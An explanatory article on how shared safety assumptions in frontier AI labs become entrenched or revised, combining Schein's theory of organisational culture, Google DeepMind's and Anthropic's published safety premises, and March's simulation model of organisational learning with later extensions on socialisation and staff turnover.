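# How shared safety assumptions in AI labs become entrenched or revised

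## What a shared safety assumption is

A shared safety assumption is a belief about the risks of an AI model, or about the safeguards around it, that members of an AI lab generally take as given when they act. For example, engineers starting a new training run usually rely on answers their colleagues already accept about whether the lab's tests would catch a dangerous skill, or whether the next model could be far more capable than the last. Organisations need such assumptions because people can't reopen every question each day. But a false assumption misleads everyone who relies on it at the same time, so there may be nobody at the lab who notices the error. How these beliefs form, why some survive contrary evidence and what changes them are both organisational and technical questions.

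### Labs and their decisions

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Frontier labs commonly publish a safety framework, a policy that links levels of model capability to required precautions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses its Frontier Safety Framework. Staff evaluate whether a model is capable of causing harm, and put security and deployment safeguards in place if it is. A system card covers a single model and describes how the lab tested it, what the testers found and which safeguards the lab added.

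Labs divide decisions about training and release in different ways, and outsiders see only part of how they do it. In general, research leaders propose a large training run, and senior executives commit the money and computing power. Before a release, specialist teams test the model, safety staff advise, and executives, who sit below a board of directors, decide. Each of these steps depends on beliefs. For example, people who design a test have to assume some way a model could do harm, and executives who read the results have to assume that the test would have exposed it.

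### The definition

One example of a shared safety assumption is the belief that a model which scores low on a lab's tests for dangerous skills does not have those skills. Shah and colleagues describe an "inability" argument for safety that depends on this assumption. In it, developers use capability tests to show that a system could not cause severe harm even if it tried. The argument works only if the tests would have revealed any dangerous skills the model had.

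A shared safety assumption is a belief that people in a lab plan around. It can exist alongside related opinions, values, policies and public statements, but it is distinct from them. One tester's view that the tests are too easy is an opinion, and it becomes a shared assumption only if colleagues start to plan around it. The view that a lab should put safety before speed is a value, because it concerns what should matter and no test score could prove it false. A rule that staff must run the tests before every release is a written policy, which people can obey or break. A press release about thorough testing is a public statement, written for an audience. A lab could change its testing rule without changing the assumption, or the reverse.

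The word "generally" in the definition implies a group. Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at MIT, argued that an analyst must identify the group before describing its culture, because defining the group by its beliefs is circular. In *Organizational Culture*, Schein (1983) says that a proper group has faced significant problems together, has seen how its solutions worked out and has taken in new members. In a large lab, the relevant group may be smaller than the company. A safety team and a product team can act on different premises, and a release decision depends most on the premises of the people who prepare and make it.

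To "take as given" means to rely on a belief, which doesn't require being certain of it. An engineer may privately think a belief is 80% likely to be true and still plan as though it were certain.

### Three levels of culture

In *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, Schein (2010) sorted the contents of a culture by how visible they are to an observer. The most visible are artefacts, which include everything a visitor can see or hear, such as the building, the jargon, the rituals and the organisation chart. Schein also counted charters and published lists of values as artefacts, so a safety framework, as a document, is one too. Artefacts are easy to observe but hard to decipher. Schein gives the example of pyramids, which the Egyptians built as tombs and the Mayans built as both temples and tombs.

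Espoused beliefs and values lie beneath the artefacts. They are the reasons members give for what they do, and they are still open to argument. Some match how the organisation works, while others are aspirations or rationalisations, and an observer has to tell them apart. Basic assumptions lie at the deepest level, where members no longer debate them and may no longer notice them. They vary little within a group, and members tend to dismiss anyone who doesn't share them as a foreigner or a crank.

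A belief can move from the middle level to the bottom. Schein imagines a young business whose sales are falling, and a manager who proposes more advertising. At first the staff treat this as only her opinion. If they try it and sales recover, they begin to share her belief, and if advertising keeps working, they forget that they ever doubted it. Only beliefs that people can test, and that keep passing, move down in this way. When a group can't test a belief, members may still confirm it to one another, and it then lasts because it comforts them, whether or not it is connected with performance.

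Beliefs about catastrophic AI risk do not fit easily into this scheme. Shah and colleagues limit their paper to severe harms, meaning incidents that could significantly harm humanity, and point out that developers cannot wait to observe such harms before deciding how to prevent them. A lab can release many models without disaster and learn little about whether its precautions would prevent one. Some of its safety beliefs may therefore rest on staff confirming one another's views, even where staff think the beliefs have been tested. This applies Schein's theory to AI labs, which he did not do himself.

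The definition of a shared safety assumption is also wider than Schein's bottom level, which consists of basic assumptions that are typically unconscious. Staff may be able to state, defend and even publish a shared safety assumption, so long as they rely on it when they act. In *Organisational culture*, Schein (1990) admitted that researchers agree on neither what culture means nor how to measure it, and that popular writers use the word for whatever values senior managers want to instil. The wider definition avoids this difficulty.

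Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how organisations learn, made a related distinction between espoused theories and theories-in-use. Espoused theories, as quoted in *TB871*, a blog post on Argyris's work, are those that people "believe in, advocate, and claim to be those which govern their actions". Theories-in-use are the ones that actually govern what people do. The two can differ without anyone lying, because people can sincerely believe the theories they espouse. Schein, who likened his basic assumptions to theories-in-use, gives the example of Hewlett-Packard, which promoted consensus and teamwork as "The HP Way", while engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead. Someone who had read only the company's literature would have misunderstood how careers there worked. Similarly, what staff at an AI lab say about a risk is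 evidence of what they assume, but what they do when the belief requires a sacrifice is usually better evidence.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a lab requires adversarial testing before each release, and most of the staff carry it out faithfully but privately think it would miss anything serious. The belief behind the policy, that such testing would find a serious danger, is not a shared assumption, because most of the staff do not hold it. They comply because managers expect it or customers ask for it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of what past disasters can teach AI developers, treats this pattern as a hazard, in which people perform risk management activities as ends in themselves, disconnected from any actual reduction of risk. It counts model-focused auditing and documentation among the AI field's unvalidated rituals. The review reasons from accidents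 in other industries and did not survey lab staff about their beliefs, so it makes the example realistic but does not show how common such cases are.

Staff who calmly go through the motions of testing probably still share some other belief, perhaps that the model is harmless anyway or that someone further down the line would catch a problem. An observer who reads the policy and concludes that the lab trusts its tests has identified the wrong belief. The organisational theorist James March used the term "organisational code" for the beliefs an organisation holds in its rules, procedures and norms, as distinct from the beliefs of its individual members. A testing rule can preserve the judgement of the people who wrote it long after their successors have stopped agreeing, so that the code contains a belief the members don't share.

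A belief that everyone holds but nobody has written down counts as a shared assumption, provided that people act on it. Schein would expect many of the most important beliefs to be of this kind, because people stop noticing a belief that keeps working. One sign of such a belief, he says, is that informants refuse to discuss the matter or treat the person who raises it as ignorant or mad. Another is what members teach newcomers, because a group that has never had to decide what to pass on has never tested whether its members agree. He thinks uncovering an unconscious assumption takes both an insider who holds it and an outsider who knows what to ask.

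Kroll and colleagues describe a medical system in which a premise of this sort caused harm. Developers built a model to direct extra care to high-risk patients, and used each patient's past healthcare costs to measure how ill the patient was. But Black patients in the United States spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. The developers were explicitly worried about bias, yet they did not notice that their choice of variable relied on the premise that spending tracks illness. For AI labs, Shah and colleagues recommend something close to Schein's remedy. They want developers to write out the argument for why a set of safeguards is sufficient, identify the assumptions it depends on, and have a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) try to break those assumptions. They would keep the red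 team separate from the people who built the safeguards, or bring in outside partners, to reduce the risk of shared blind spots.

An unwritten belief is not a shared safety assumption if no decision depends on it. If everyone at a lab thinks that models will never do original chemistry, but the staff still test for chemical weapons knowledge and restrict it, the belief is a common opinion. It becomes an assumption when someone cites it as a reason to skip the test.

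### Assumptions that Google DeepMind has stated

Labs seldom set out their premises at length, but the paper by Shah and colleagues, which Google DeepMind published in April 2025, has a long section on five "core assumptions" about how artificial general intelligence (AGI) will develop. In the paper, AGI means a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Its thirty authors include Shane Legg, one of the company's founders.

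The first assumption is that developers will keep making progress within the current paradigm, by scaling up computing power and data, by learning and search, and by finding more efficient algorithms. The authors consider two ways this could fail. Progress might stall before AI becomes capable of severe harm. Much of their research would then lose relevance, but they say their approach would "fail relatively gracefully" because the danger would also shrink. Or a new paradigm might replace the current one, in which case many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to fundamentally reconsider the approach. They think such a shift is unlikely, partly because money and expertise are concentrated in existing methods, but they concede that many have happened before.

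They also assume that there is no human ceiling, so AI will keep improving after it equals the most capable people. As evidence, they cite chess, where the best program had an Elo rating of 3643 in 2024 against a human record of 2882. They also looked for a principled reason why progress should stop at human level and found none. Their plan therefore assumes that human overseers alone will not be enough, and that AI systems will have to help supervise other AI systems. They do not discuss what would happen if there were a human ceiling, though supervision would presumably be easier than they fear.

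On timelines, the paper assumes uncertainty and treats powerful AI as plausible by 2030. It therefore favours "anytime" safeguards, which developers could add quickly to existing training methods, and leaves slower foundational research out of scope. Again, it does not say what would follow if the assumption were wrong. If powerful AI were certain to be decades away, the likely harm would be neglect of the slower research, which the paper does call worth funding.

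The fourth assumption is that progress could accelerate as AI takes over AI research. In the paper's growth model, *A* is the efficiency of AI software, λ measures the returns to research effort, and β measures how fast returns diminish as ideas accumulate. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power *c*, then efficiency grows as d*A*/d*t* = θ*c*^λ*A*^γ, where θ is a constant and γ = λ − β + 1. Growth is hyperbolic, meaning that *A* would reach infinity in finite time, when γ exceeds 1, or equivalently when λ/β exceeds 1. For computer chess, the field with the best data, the paper cites an estimate of 0.83 for this ratio, with a standard error of 0.15. In four other fields the median estimate is above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The paper concludes that hyperbolic growth is plausible and that safety work would itself need AI assistance to keep up.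 It does not discuss what follows if the acceleration never comes.

The plan depends most on approximate continuity, the assumption that general capabilities will not jump by large, discontinuous amounts relative to the computing power, data and research effort that go in. The assumption allows progress at any speed in calendar time. The plan uses it to justify testing methods as capabilities grow and putting off dangers that are not yet on the horizon. According to the plan, some major unforeseen problem would be very likely if developers went in a single step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete. Even without such an extreme jump, the less predictable progress is, the wider safety margins must be, until adequate protection becomes economically infeasible. The plan can tolerate surprises that are small, rare and confined to narrow skills.

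Shah and colleagues offer decent but mixed evidence that AI progress is continuous. Researchers have predicted scores on broad sets of tasks to within 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in computing power. On single tasks, Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to above 90 per cent in one step. Some researchers attribute apparent jumps to the scoring method, but Shah and colleagues warn against taking too much comfort from that, since analysts may pick the smoother measure only after seeing the jump. They also worry that someone outside a lab could discover a technique that suddenly makes released models much more capable.

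The paper also makes assumptions outside its numbered list. Its plan for preventing misuse assumes that dangerous capabilities will arise in frontier models from centralised developers. If they arose instead from combinations of parts that are each easy to copy, a malicious user could rebuild the part that carries the safeguards and leave the safeguards out. The paper also sets aside the possibility that a system's goals drift as it reasons, because such reasoning looked much too weak in April 2025. If it became strong enough, it could invalidate any safety that came from training, and the paper recommends that developers keep watching for it. The numbered list itself varies within the paper, since the extended abstract has only four assumptions and omits the continuation of the current paradigm.

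The three assumptions for which the paper describes no failure are all cautious claims that something dangerous is possible. A lab that makes one of them wrongly will mostly have wasted effort, whereas a lab that wrongly assumes continuity will be unprepared. Continuity is therefore the most informative item on the list for an outsider, because believing it would save the lab the most work.

These may not be shared safety assumptions at Google DeepMind. In Schein's terms, they are espoused beliefs set out in an artefact, the paper itself. The paper lists objections to them, which shows that the researchers who wrote it still regard them as debatable. It is good evidence of what the company's safety researchers thought in 2025, but much weaker evidence of what executives took for granted when they scheduled a training run.

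### Inferring a lab's assumptions from outside

Schein thought it especially dangerous to infer assumptions from artefacts alone, because observers interpret artefacts through their own feelings. Someone who equates informality with idleness will see a relaxed office as inefficient. Likewise, readers who already distrust AI companies will see recklessness in a safety framework that admirers consider prudent.

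Frameworks and system cards record what a lab was willing to commit to in public, and when. They are weaker evidence of what the lab believes, because the drafters know that lawyers, regulators, customers and recruits will read them. Omissions from a framework are hard to interpret, since staff may have thought a point too obvious to mention or may never have thought of it. Readers can compare successive versions, but an assumption has been revised only if the lab's beliefs have changed, and new wording can also come from legal advice or from a rival's decision to weaken its own commitments.

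Conduct under pressure is harder to fake. When a deadline or a competitor makes a precaution harder to maintain, the lab's choice reflects its theory-in-use. But the choice depends on both beliefs and incentives, which are difficult for outsiders to separate. Kroll and colleagues recount how Boeing, under business pressure, cut back safety work on a new subsystem of its 737 MAX-8 airliner. The company argued to regulators that the subsystem's record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. There were key differences in the airliner, which nobody communicated to the pilots, and fatal accidents followed. Boeing's managers may have believed the argument or merely found it useful, and their conduct looks the same either way. It is similarly hard to tell why a lab releases a model despite an unresolved warning. Its leaders may think the risk is small, or they may think it is real but fear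 losing the market more. The public record is also skewed, because conduct becomes public mostly when something has gone wrong, and there is little evidence about organisations that held the same beliefs but had no accident.

Former employees can report what nobody wrote down. They come close to combining the insider and the outsider whom Schein thought necessary, because they once worked within the assumption and no longer do. But people who leave over safety are a selected group, since they disagreed with the shared view, and they may have grievances, a new employer or a confidentiality agreement. Each also knew only part of the lab, and only until they left. Colleagues who stayed because they found the shared view reasonable have less reason to describe it publicly, and they risk more if they criticise it.

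These sources are distorted in different directions, so agreement between them is better evidence than a large amount of material from any one. An outsider can be fairly confident that a lab holds an assumption if it appears in the lab's framework, executives relied on it even when that meant giving something up, and a critical former employee recalls nobody questioning it. Schein also suggested judging the strength of a culture indirectly, by looking for the conditions that produce a strong one: founders with similar backgrounds, stable membership, newcomers who resemble existing members, and intense experiences that all the members went through together. Outsiders can observe some of these conditions, which indicate how uniform a lab's beliefs are likely to be but not what those beliefs are.

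## How a lab and its staff come to hold the same beliefs

A lab's shared safety assumptions come partly from its founders, who write the first rules and hire the first staff. People who join later pick up beliefs from the existing rules and habits, and sometimes a member whose beliefs are more accurate gets a rule changed. Organisational theorists have studied the founding period and built mathematical models of this later exchange, the simplest of which a reader can work through by hand.

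### Founding beliefs

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that organisations keep features of the period in which they began. His essay, which Cambridge University Press has republished as *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (2010), starts from the idea that the history of a type of organisation determines part of its present structure. Researchers now call the effect imprinting. According to *Imprinting*, an entry in The Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management, Stinchcombe thought that the resources available at founding shape an organisation, and considerable historical evidence shows that organisations from the same period and region are disproportionately similar.

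Stinchcombe's thesis is about the form of organisations, but it plausibly extends to what their members believe, because founders choose their first colleagues and write the first procedures, and later staff learn from both.

In its 2023 strategy essay *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic wrote that a major reason it exists is the belief that safety researchers need to work on frontier models. It gave four arguments for this. Many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model helps train itself against a written set of principles. Researchers also need to see how the methods change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only work on large models could produce compelling evidence of the danger. Using another company's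 model through an interface would not be enough, because some of the research requires a lab to develop the systems itself.

If this belief were false, and researchers could do the same work on small models, Anthropic would lose much of its safety argument for training large ones. The company also admitted that research done for safety might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It weighed this against the risk that the most cautious researchers would only study systems far behind the frontier.

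The founders' earlier work helps explain the belief. In 2019 several of them developed scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers add computing power and data, and the same team led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. At that time, it seemed possible that difficulties with logical reasoning, long-term memory and a few other abilities would stop progress. By 2023 models had overcome several of these difficulties, and Anthropic reported that most of its people had become increasingly convinced that rapid progress would continue. This resembles Schein's account of how an opinion becomes an assumption after it works repeatedly. But the successful prediction was that larger models would be more capable, which only partly supports the separate claim that safety research needs the largest models.

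Anthropic said that its concerns about frontier research drove its approach to hiring, corporate governance, deployment, security and partnerships. Those concerns therefore affected both who joined and which rules newcomers found. The company thought there was a more than 10% chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade, and said that nearly all the internal disagreement was about how far capabilities would jump for a given increase in computing power.

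In the essay, Anthropic acknowledges that it could be wrong, professes little attachment to its research plans, and says that nobody should develop very advanced AI if AI safety proves essentially unsolvable. But the fourth argument for frontier research makes this harder to act on. If only work on large models can produce compelling evidence of danger, a lab has to keep building them to find out whether it should stop.

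Critics have questioned how well the essay explains the company's conduct. In a note on Anthropic's *Core Views*, the independent researcher Andy Matuschak objected that it never discusses the incentives of founders, funders or employees, all of whom he expects to face enormous pressure to accelerate. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, alleges more specifically that Anthropic's leaders gave early staff and investors the impression that the company would not push the frontier of capability, and later released models that did so without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, because it depends on what people understood from the leaders years ago. If it is true, imprinting alone would not explain why the belief that safety work needs frontier models survived while the belief that the company should stay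 behind the leading labs did not.

One company's history can't confirm or refute Stinchcombe's thesis. The founding belief may have lasted because it was right, or because the company's income came to depend on it, and an outsider couldn't tell either of these from an imprint.

### March's model of mutual learning

Founding beliefs can change, because staff learn from the organisation and the organisation changes its rules in response to staff. March (1991) simulated this process on a computer in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. In the basic version nobody joins or leaves and the facts never change, though he relaxed both conditions later in the paper. No known study fits the model to an AI lab, so any comparison with a lab is an interpretation.

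The model has a reality, a group of members and an organisational code. Reality consists of *m* separate facts, each of which the computer sets at random to 1 or −1. At a lab, one of these might be whether a certain test would catch a dangerous skill. Each of the *n* members has a belief of 1, −1 or 0 about every fact, where 0 means no opinion. The three values are equally likely at the start, so with 30 facts the average member is right about ten, wrong about ten and undecided about ten. The code also has an entry for each fact, and every entry starts at 0, so the organisation has no official view on anything at first.

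Members' beliefs and the code influence each other in every period. If the code's entry is nonzero and differs from a member's belief, the member adopts it with probability *p*₁, the socialisation rate. If the entry is 0, the member's belief does not change.

At the same time, the code learns from some of the members, which in practice means that people rewrite its rules and norms. These members form the "superior group", which consists of everyone whose beliefs match reality on more facts than the code does. For each fact, the code may switch to the majority view within that group. It switches with probability 1 − (1 − *p*₂)^*k*, where *p*₂ is the code learning rate and *k* is the number of superior members who differ from the code minus the number who agree with it. With *p*₂ = 0.1, the chance is about 41% when *k* is 5 and about 88% when *k* is 20.

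In the first period almost everyone belongs to the superior group, because an empty code has no correct entries. The first entries therefore record what most members happened to believe. Those beliefs started out random, so the majority is wrong about as often as it is right. As the code improves, fewer members have more accurate beliefs than the code contains, so its updates come from a more select group.

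Every change in the model removes a difference between the code and its members, so their beliefs converge until everyone agrees with the code about every fact. The consensus is then permanent, because no member knows more than the code and members have nothing left to copy from it.

The consensus may also be false. Neither the members' beliefs nor the code is checked against reality, so beliefs improve only when they are copied from someone who is already right. The mistakes of well-informed members also enter the code, and other members then adopt them. If everyone who was right about a fact adopts the code's error before the code changes, nobody in the organisation knows the truth any more.

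An error can survive even when somebody knows the truth. Suppose the code is right about 18 facts out of 30, and one member is right about only 15, including one the code has wrong. She is outside the superior group, so the code can't learn from her, and in each period she may adopt its mistake. Similarly, a lab might ignore a junior employee who has found a real flaw in a safety test, because she knows less than her colleagues about most other things.

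### What the simulations found

March ran the simulation 80 times for each combination of learning rates, with 30 facts and 50 members, and measured how much of reality the final consensus got right. Slow socialisation led to a more accurate consensus than fast socialisation, particularly when the code learned quickly, and that combination produced by far the most accurate consensus. He reported that the exact figures depend on the number of facts and members, but that the general pattern does not.

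March explains this as a conflict between members' short-term gains and the organisation's long-term ones. The code is consistently closer to reality than the average member's beliefs, so a member who copies it quickly tends to benefit. But the code can learn only from people who differ from it, and people who copy it quickly soon stop differing. Slow learners keep their unusual beliefs long enough for the code to adopt the accurate ones. In March's terms, slow learners provide exploration, the search for new possibilities, while fast learners are better at exploitation, the use of what the organisation already knows.

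When socialisation was fast, the consensus was more accurate if the code learned slowly. March gives no specific reason, but the model's rules suggest one. A code that learns fast takes a position on most facts in the first few periods, when it is copying an almost random majority, and members who learn fast adopt those positions straight away. A slow code leaves more of its entries at 0, so members keep their own beliefs about those facts until the superior group has become more selective.

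March then split the members into fast learners, with a socialisation rate of 0.9, and slow learners, with a rate of 0.1, and kept the code learning rate at 0.5. Whatever the average socialisation rate, the mixed group reached a more accurate consensus than a group in which everyone learned at that rate. After 20 periods, before the members had reached a consensus, slow learners had contributed a disproportionate share of the improvement, but fast learners had gained more from it because they copied the improved code sooner.

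Individuals have no obvious reason to be slow learners. An employee who is slow to accept her lab's view of its risks may be wrong more often than her colleagues, and may look worse for it. The lab gains from the few points on which she is right, but most of that gain goes to other people.

### One dissenter against the code

An exact solution makes it easier to see why slow socialisation helps. Jo (2024), in *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning*, reduced reality to a single fact and removed the option of having no opinion. Jo writes *p* for the socialisation rate and *q* for the code learning rate. In the simplest case, one member is right, while the code and all the other members are wrong. Each period can then end in one of these ways:

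- The code learns from the dissenter, with probability *q*. The code is now right and stays right, and everyone eventually copies it. This is true even if the dissenter gives in during the same period, because the code has copied her earlier belief.
- The code fails to learn and the dissenter gives in, with probability *p*(1 − *q*). Nobody is right any more, so the error is permanent.
- Neither of them changes, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), and the next period starts from the same position.

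Let *W* be the probability that the truth wins in the end. It can win in the current period, or the period can change nothing and the truth can win later, so *W* = *q* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*W*. Solving for *W* gives Jo's result:

*W* = *q* / (*p* + *q* − *pq*)

The formula gives these probabilities that the truth wins:

| Code learning rate | Socialisation rate 0.1 | Socialisation rate 0.5 | Socialisation rate 0.9 |
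|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

When the code learns at a rate of 0.2, raising the socialisation rate from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the chance of a correct consensus from 0.71 to 0.22. Jo explains that while the code is wrong, fast socialisation makes the dissenter more likely to give in before the code has learned from her. Once the code is right, the truth will spread anyway, and fast socialisation only saves time. The calculation gives no weight to that time, though it might matter a great deal to a lab that has to decide about a release next month.

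When both rates are small, *pq* is negligible and the formula is close to *q*/(*p* + *q*), so the result depends on how fast the code learns compared with the members. If both rates triple but stay small, the organisation has about the same chance of reaching the truth but gets there sooner.

Jo also analysed two dissenters who learn at different rates. If the code again learns at a rate of 0.2 and both dissenters have a socialisation rate of 0.5, his formula gives a 42% chance that the truth wins. If one dissenter has a rate of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is the same but the chance rises to 72%. Almost all of this comes from the slow learner, who would have a 71% chance alone. The mixture helps because the dissenters are less likely to both adopt the code's belief before the code has learned from either of them.

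March's code starts with no views, but founders give a real organisation many views before most of its staff arrive. Jo's lone dissenter is therefore a closer match for a lab whose founders were wrong about something. New employees there start to absorb the mistake on their first day, and whether it persists depends on someone changing the rules before the last person who knows better accepts it. If the founders were right, fast socialisation does no harm on that point.

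The simplification also removes March's result that a higher code learning rate can reduce accuracy when socialisation is fast. In Jo's closed system a higher rate always improves accuracy, because with only one fact, any member who knows more than the code is right about it. In March's model the code can learn from someone who is well informed in general but wrong about the fact it is copying.

### How well the assumptions fit a lab

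The members of the organization in March's model never observe reality, but a lab's staff run experiments on their AI models every day. Anthropic describes such experiments as its main source of "ground truth" in safety research. Errors about ordinary faults, such as rude or false answers, are less likely to become permanent than in March's model, because somebody will probably notice the faults and report them. March's assumption that members never observe reality is more realistic for catastrophic risks, where staff may have little to go on except one another's views. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

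The model also assumes that better-informed members can be identified. The computer finds this superior group by comparing members' beliefs with reality, which nobody inside the organisation can see. A real lab has to use indirect signs, such as seniority, past forecasts or research results, and these may be poor guides on questions about safety. A researcher who correctly predicted that larger models would be more capable has earned some authority on that subject, but colleagues may also defer to her about safeguards, where her record is much weaker evidence of good judgement. If a lab often picks the wrong people to learn from, a higher code learning rate would spread their mistakes faster.

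A further assumption is that members never learn from each other directly, so colleagues can't persuade or pressure a lone dissenter, and she can't win any of them over. Her chance is therefore the same among ten people as among five thousand, and the number of colleagues does not appear in Jo's formula. *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation* (Chanda, Ray and Mckelvey, 2018) lists eleven simulation studies that build on March's model, several of which allow direct learning.

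*Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model* (Miller, Zhao and Calantone, 2006) places members of an organisation at locations in a space, so that they can learn from those nearby or search further away. It also separates knowledge that people can write down from tacit knowledge, which passes only through direct contact. Learning from distant members can carry good ideas across an organisation, but the paper found that this is redundant if the organisation's code of shared beliefs already does so. At a lab, an experienced tester's sense that a model is behaving oddly may be partly tacit. A new colleague could acquire it by working beside her, but could not learn all of it from a safety framework.

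Fang, Lee and Schilling (2010), in *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design*, removed the code, put members into partly isolated groups and had them learn directly from one another. The same researchers had already described the basic mechanism in a working paper, *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks* (2006), in which people compare their performance and imitate those who do better. According to Chanda and colleagues, a moderate number of links between the groups produced the highest long-run performance. The likely reason is that groups with few links can't pass on what they discover, while groups with many links all settle on the same answer too early. This suggests that a safety team with its own premises is useful to a lab, so long as it stays in contact with the teams that build and release models. The simulation can't show how much contact would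 be moderate for a real company.

How people communicate may also matter. Kane and Alavi (2005), in *Information Technology and Organizational Learning*, modelled face-to-face exchange, communication through technology and stores of recorded knowledge as separate channels. Chanda and colleagues report that in a later version of this work, each technology affected learning differently. Staff who learn about a risk from a shared document might therefore reach agreement at a different speed from staff who argue about it in person.

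Other extensions limit March's advice to socialise people slowly. In *Organizational learning with forgetting*, Miller and Martignoni (2016) allowed members to forget what they had learned. They found that slower learning was then not always better, and that faster learning between members often made beliefs more diverse.

In March's version, correct and incorrect beliefs are equally common at first. Chanda and colleagues replaced a share of each member's beliefs with wrong ones and ran each experiment 10,000 times. When members began with far too many wrong beliefs, the result reversed, and organisations with mostly fast learners ended up knowing more than those with mostly slow learners. Chanda and colleagues argue that this happens because the code takes in many mistakes from such a group, and slow learners keep more of their few correct beliefs when most other members learn fast. Even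 so, organisations that started this way ended up with less than half the knowledge of those that started with March's mixture or a better one.

It is unclear which starting point better describes an AI lab. If new staff arrive with varied and independent opinions about a risk, March's assumption is reasonable. If most of them learned the same mistaken view at university or another lab, the reversed result may apply. In that case, a lab that relied on slow socialisation to correct the error would do worse.

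All these findings come from simulations, so they show what follows from a set of rules but not whether real organisations follow those rules. The influence of March's paper does not settle that question. Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting James March (1991)*, analysed 3,949 articles that cite the paper and found that few scholars had extended his simulation. Most of the research had moved towards innovation and the performance of whole firms, and paid little attention to how individuals and organisations learn from each other.

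### What the two rates could stand for

At a lab, the socialisation rate would be how readily employees adopt the accepted view of a risk. Induction courses, close work with senior colleagues and promotions that reward fitting in could all raise it. It would be lower where staff can keep working on an unpopular hypothesis without losing status. Recruiting people who already agree with the lab would not affect the rate, because it changes the beliefs members start with rather than how readily they change those beliefs.

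The code learning rate would reflect how readily a lab rewrites its test thresholds, release rules and safety framework when better-informed staff find fault with them. It probably depends on whether testers' reports reach the people who draft the rules, and on how many managers have to approve a change. Counting revisions would measure it poorly, because the rate covers only changes towards the views of better-informed staff.

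Some rules can both help and harm safety. A lab might make its framework difficult to amend so that executives can't weaken it under commercial pressure, but the same rule would slow down a researcher who has found that one of the framework's tests doesn't work. In March's model, such a rule is just a lower code learning rate, because the code changes only in response to members whose beliefs are more accurate, and nobody tries to make it worse.

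No known study measures either rate at an AI lab. A lab could estimate the socialisation rate by asking recruits the same questions about risk when they arrive and every few months afterwards, and counting how often those who disagreed with its position came to share it. The estimate would be too high if recruits had only learned which answer to give, or if they had changed their minds because of new evidence. The code learning rate is harder to estimate, because the lab would need to know which staff were better informed, and for catastrophic risks there may be no outcome to check their beliefs against. The lab could start with questions that can be answered within months, such as how the next model will score on a test for dangerous skills, and see whether the people who forecast well influenced later rules.

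## What hiring and departures do to a lab's beliefs

In the basic version of March's model, the same fifty people stay throughout. Real labs hire and lose people all the time, and this turnover affects a lab's beliefs in four ways. Newcomers bring beliefs the lab didn't have. Colleagues then socialise the newcomers, and many of those beliefs disappear. People who leave take knowledge with them, including reasons that nobody wrote down. Selection also determines who joins and who stays, because people choose where to work, labs choose whom to hire, and those who disagree with a lab are more likely to leave.

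When a safety researcher leaves, the lab loses what she knew, but her replacement may notice a problem she had stopped seeing.

### Turnover in March's model

March added turnover by giving every member the same probability, *p*₃, of leaving in each period. A recruit with random beliefs replaced each member who left. March set the code learning rate at 0.5, kept the facts constant, and measured how accurate the code was after 20 periods.

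Moderate turnover made the code more accurate when socialisation was fast, but turnover made it less accurate when socialisation was slow. In both cases the average member knew less, because turnover gave people less time to learn.

The improvement comes from recruits' correct beliefs that are not yet in the code. Recruits in the model know less, on average, than the people they replace, but the few correct beliefs they have are more likely to be new. Most of what long-serving members know is already in the code, so they can add little to it.

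A rough calculation from the model's rules shows why the speed of socialisation matters. Suppose the code is correct on 20 of 30 facts, and ignore any later changes to it. A recruit can influence the code only if she is right about more than 20 facts. The chance of that on arrival is less than one in 20,000, so she first has to learn most of what the code has right. At a socialisation rate of 0.9, she adopts the code's position on about nine-tenths of their differences within one period. Her chance of being right about more facts than the code then rises to about 9%, because she has learned nearly everything it has right and may still hold a correct belief about something it has wrong. At a rate of 0.1, she needs about 22 periods to learn as much. If a tenth of the members leave each period, only about one recruit in ten stays that long.

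In March's model, recruits hold random beliefs because the code has no influence on who gets hired. He warned that turnover would be a much less efficient source of new ideas if recruits' beliefs were already close to the code. A lab that hires people who agree with it therefore gets few new ideas from turnover but still has most of its disadvantages.

### How much turnover helps

March's result does not establish how much turnover is best. In *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, Rodan (2005) extended the model, starting from March's own program. He ran each simulation for 200 periods, ten times as long as March's turnover test, and tried much smaller rates of turnover. In a stable world, the organisation's members knew most when about 1% of them left in each period, on average about 8% more than with no turnover. Higher rates reduced what they knew. The benefit of turnover was considerably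 larger in a changing world.

Unlike March, Rodan found that a little turnover helped even when socialisation was slow. The results probably differ because Rodan's longer runs gave slow learners time to absorb the code, and because the helpful turnover rates were too small to show up in March's test. The best turnover rate was about ten times higher with fast socialisation than with slow.

Rodan's results also limit March's advice to socialise people slowly. Slow socialisation produced more knowledge only when turnover was very low, below about 0.3% per period in a stable world. Above 3%, organisations that socialised people quickly knew more. At that rate, newcomers already supplied plenty of variety, so the organisation gained more from teaching them what it knew.

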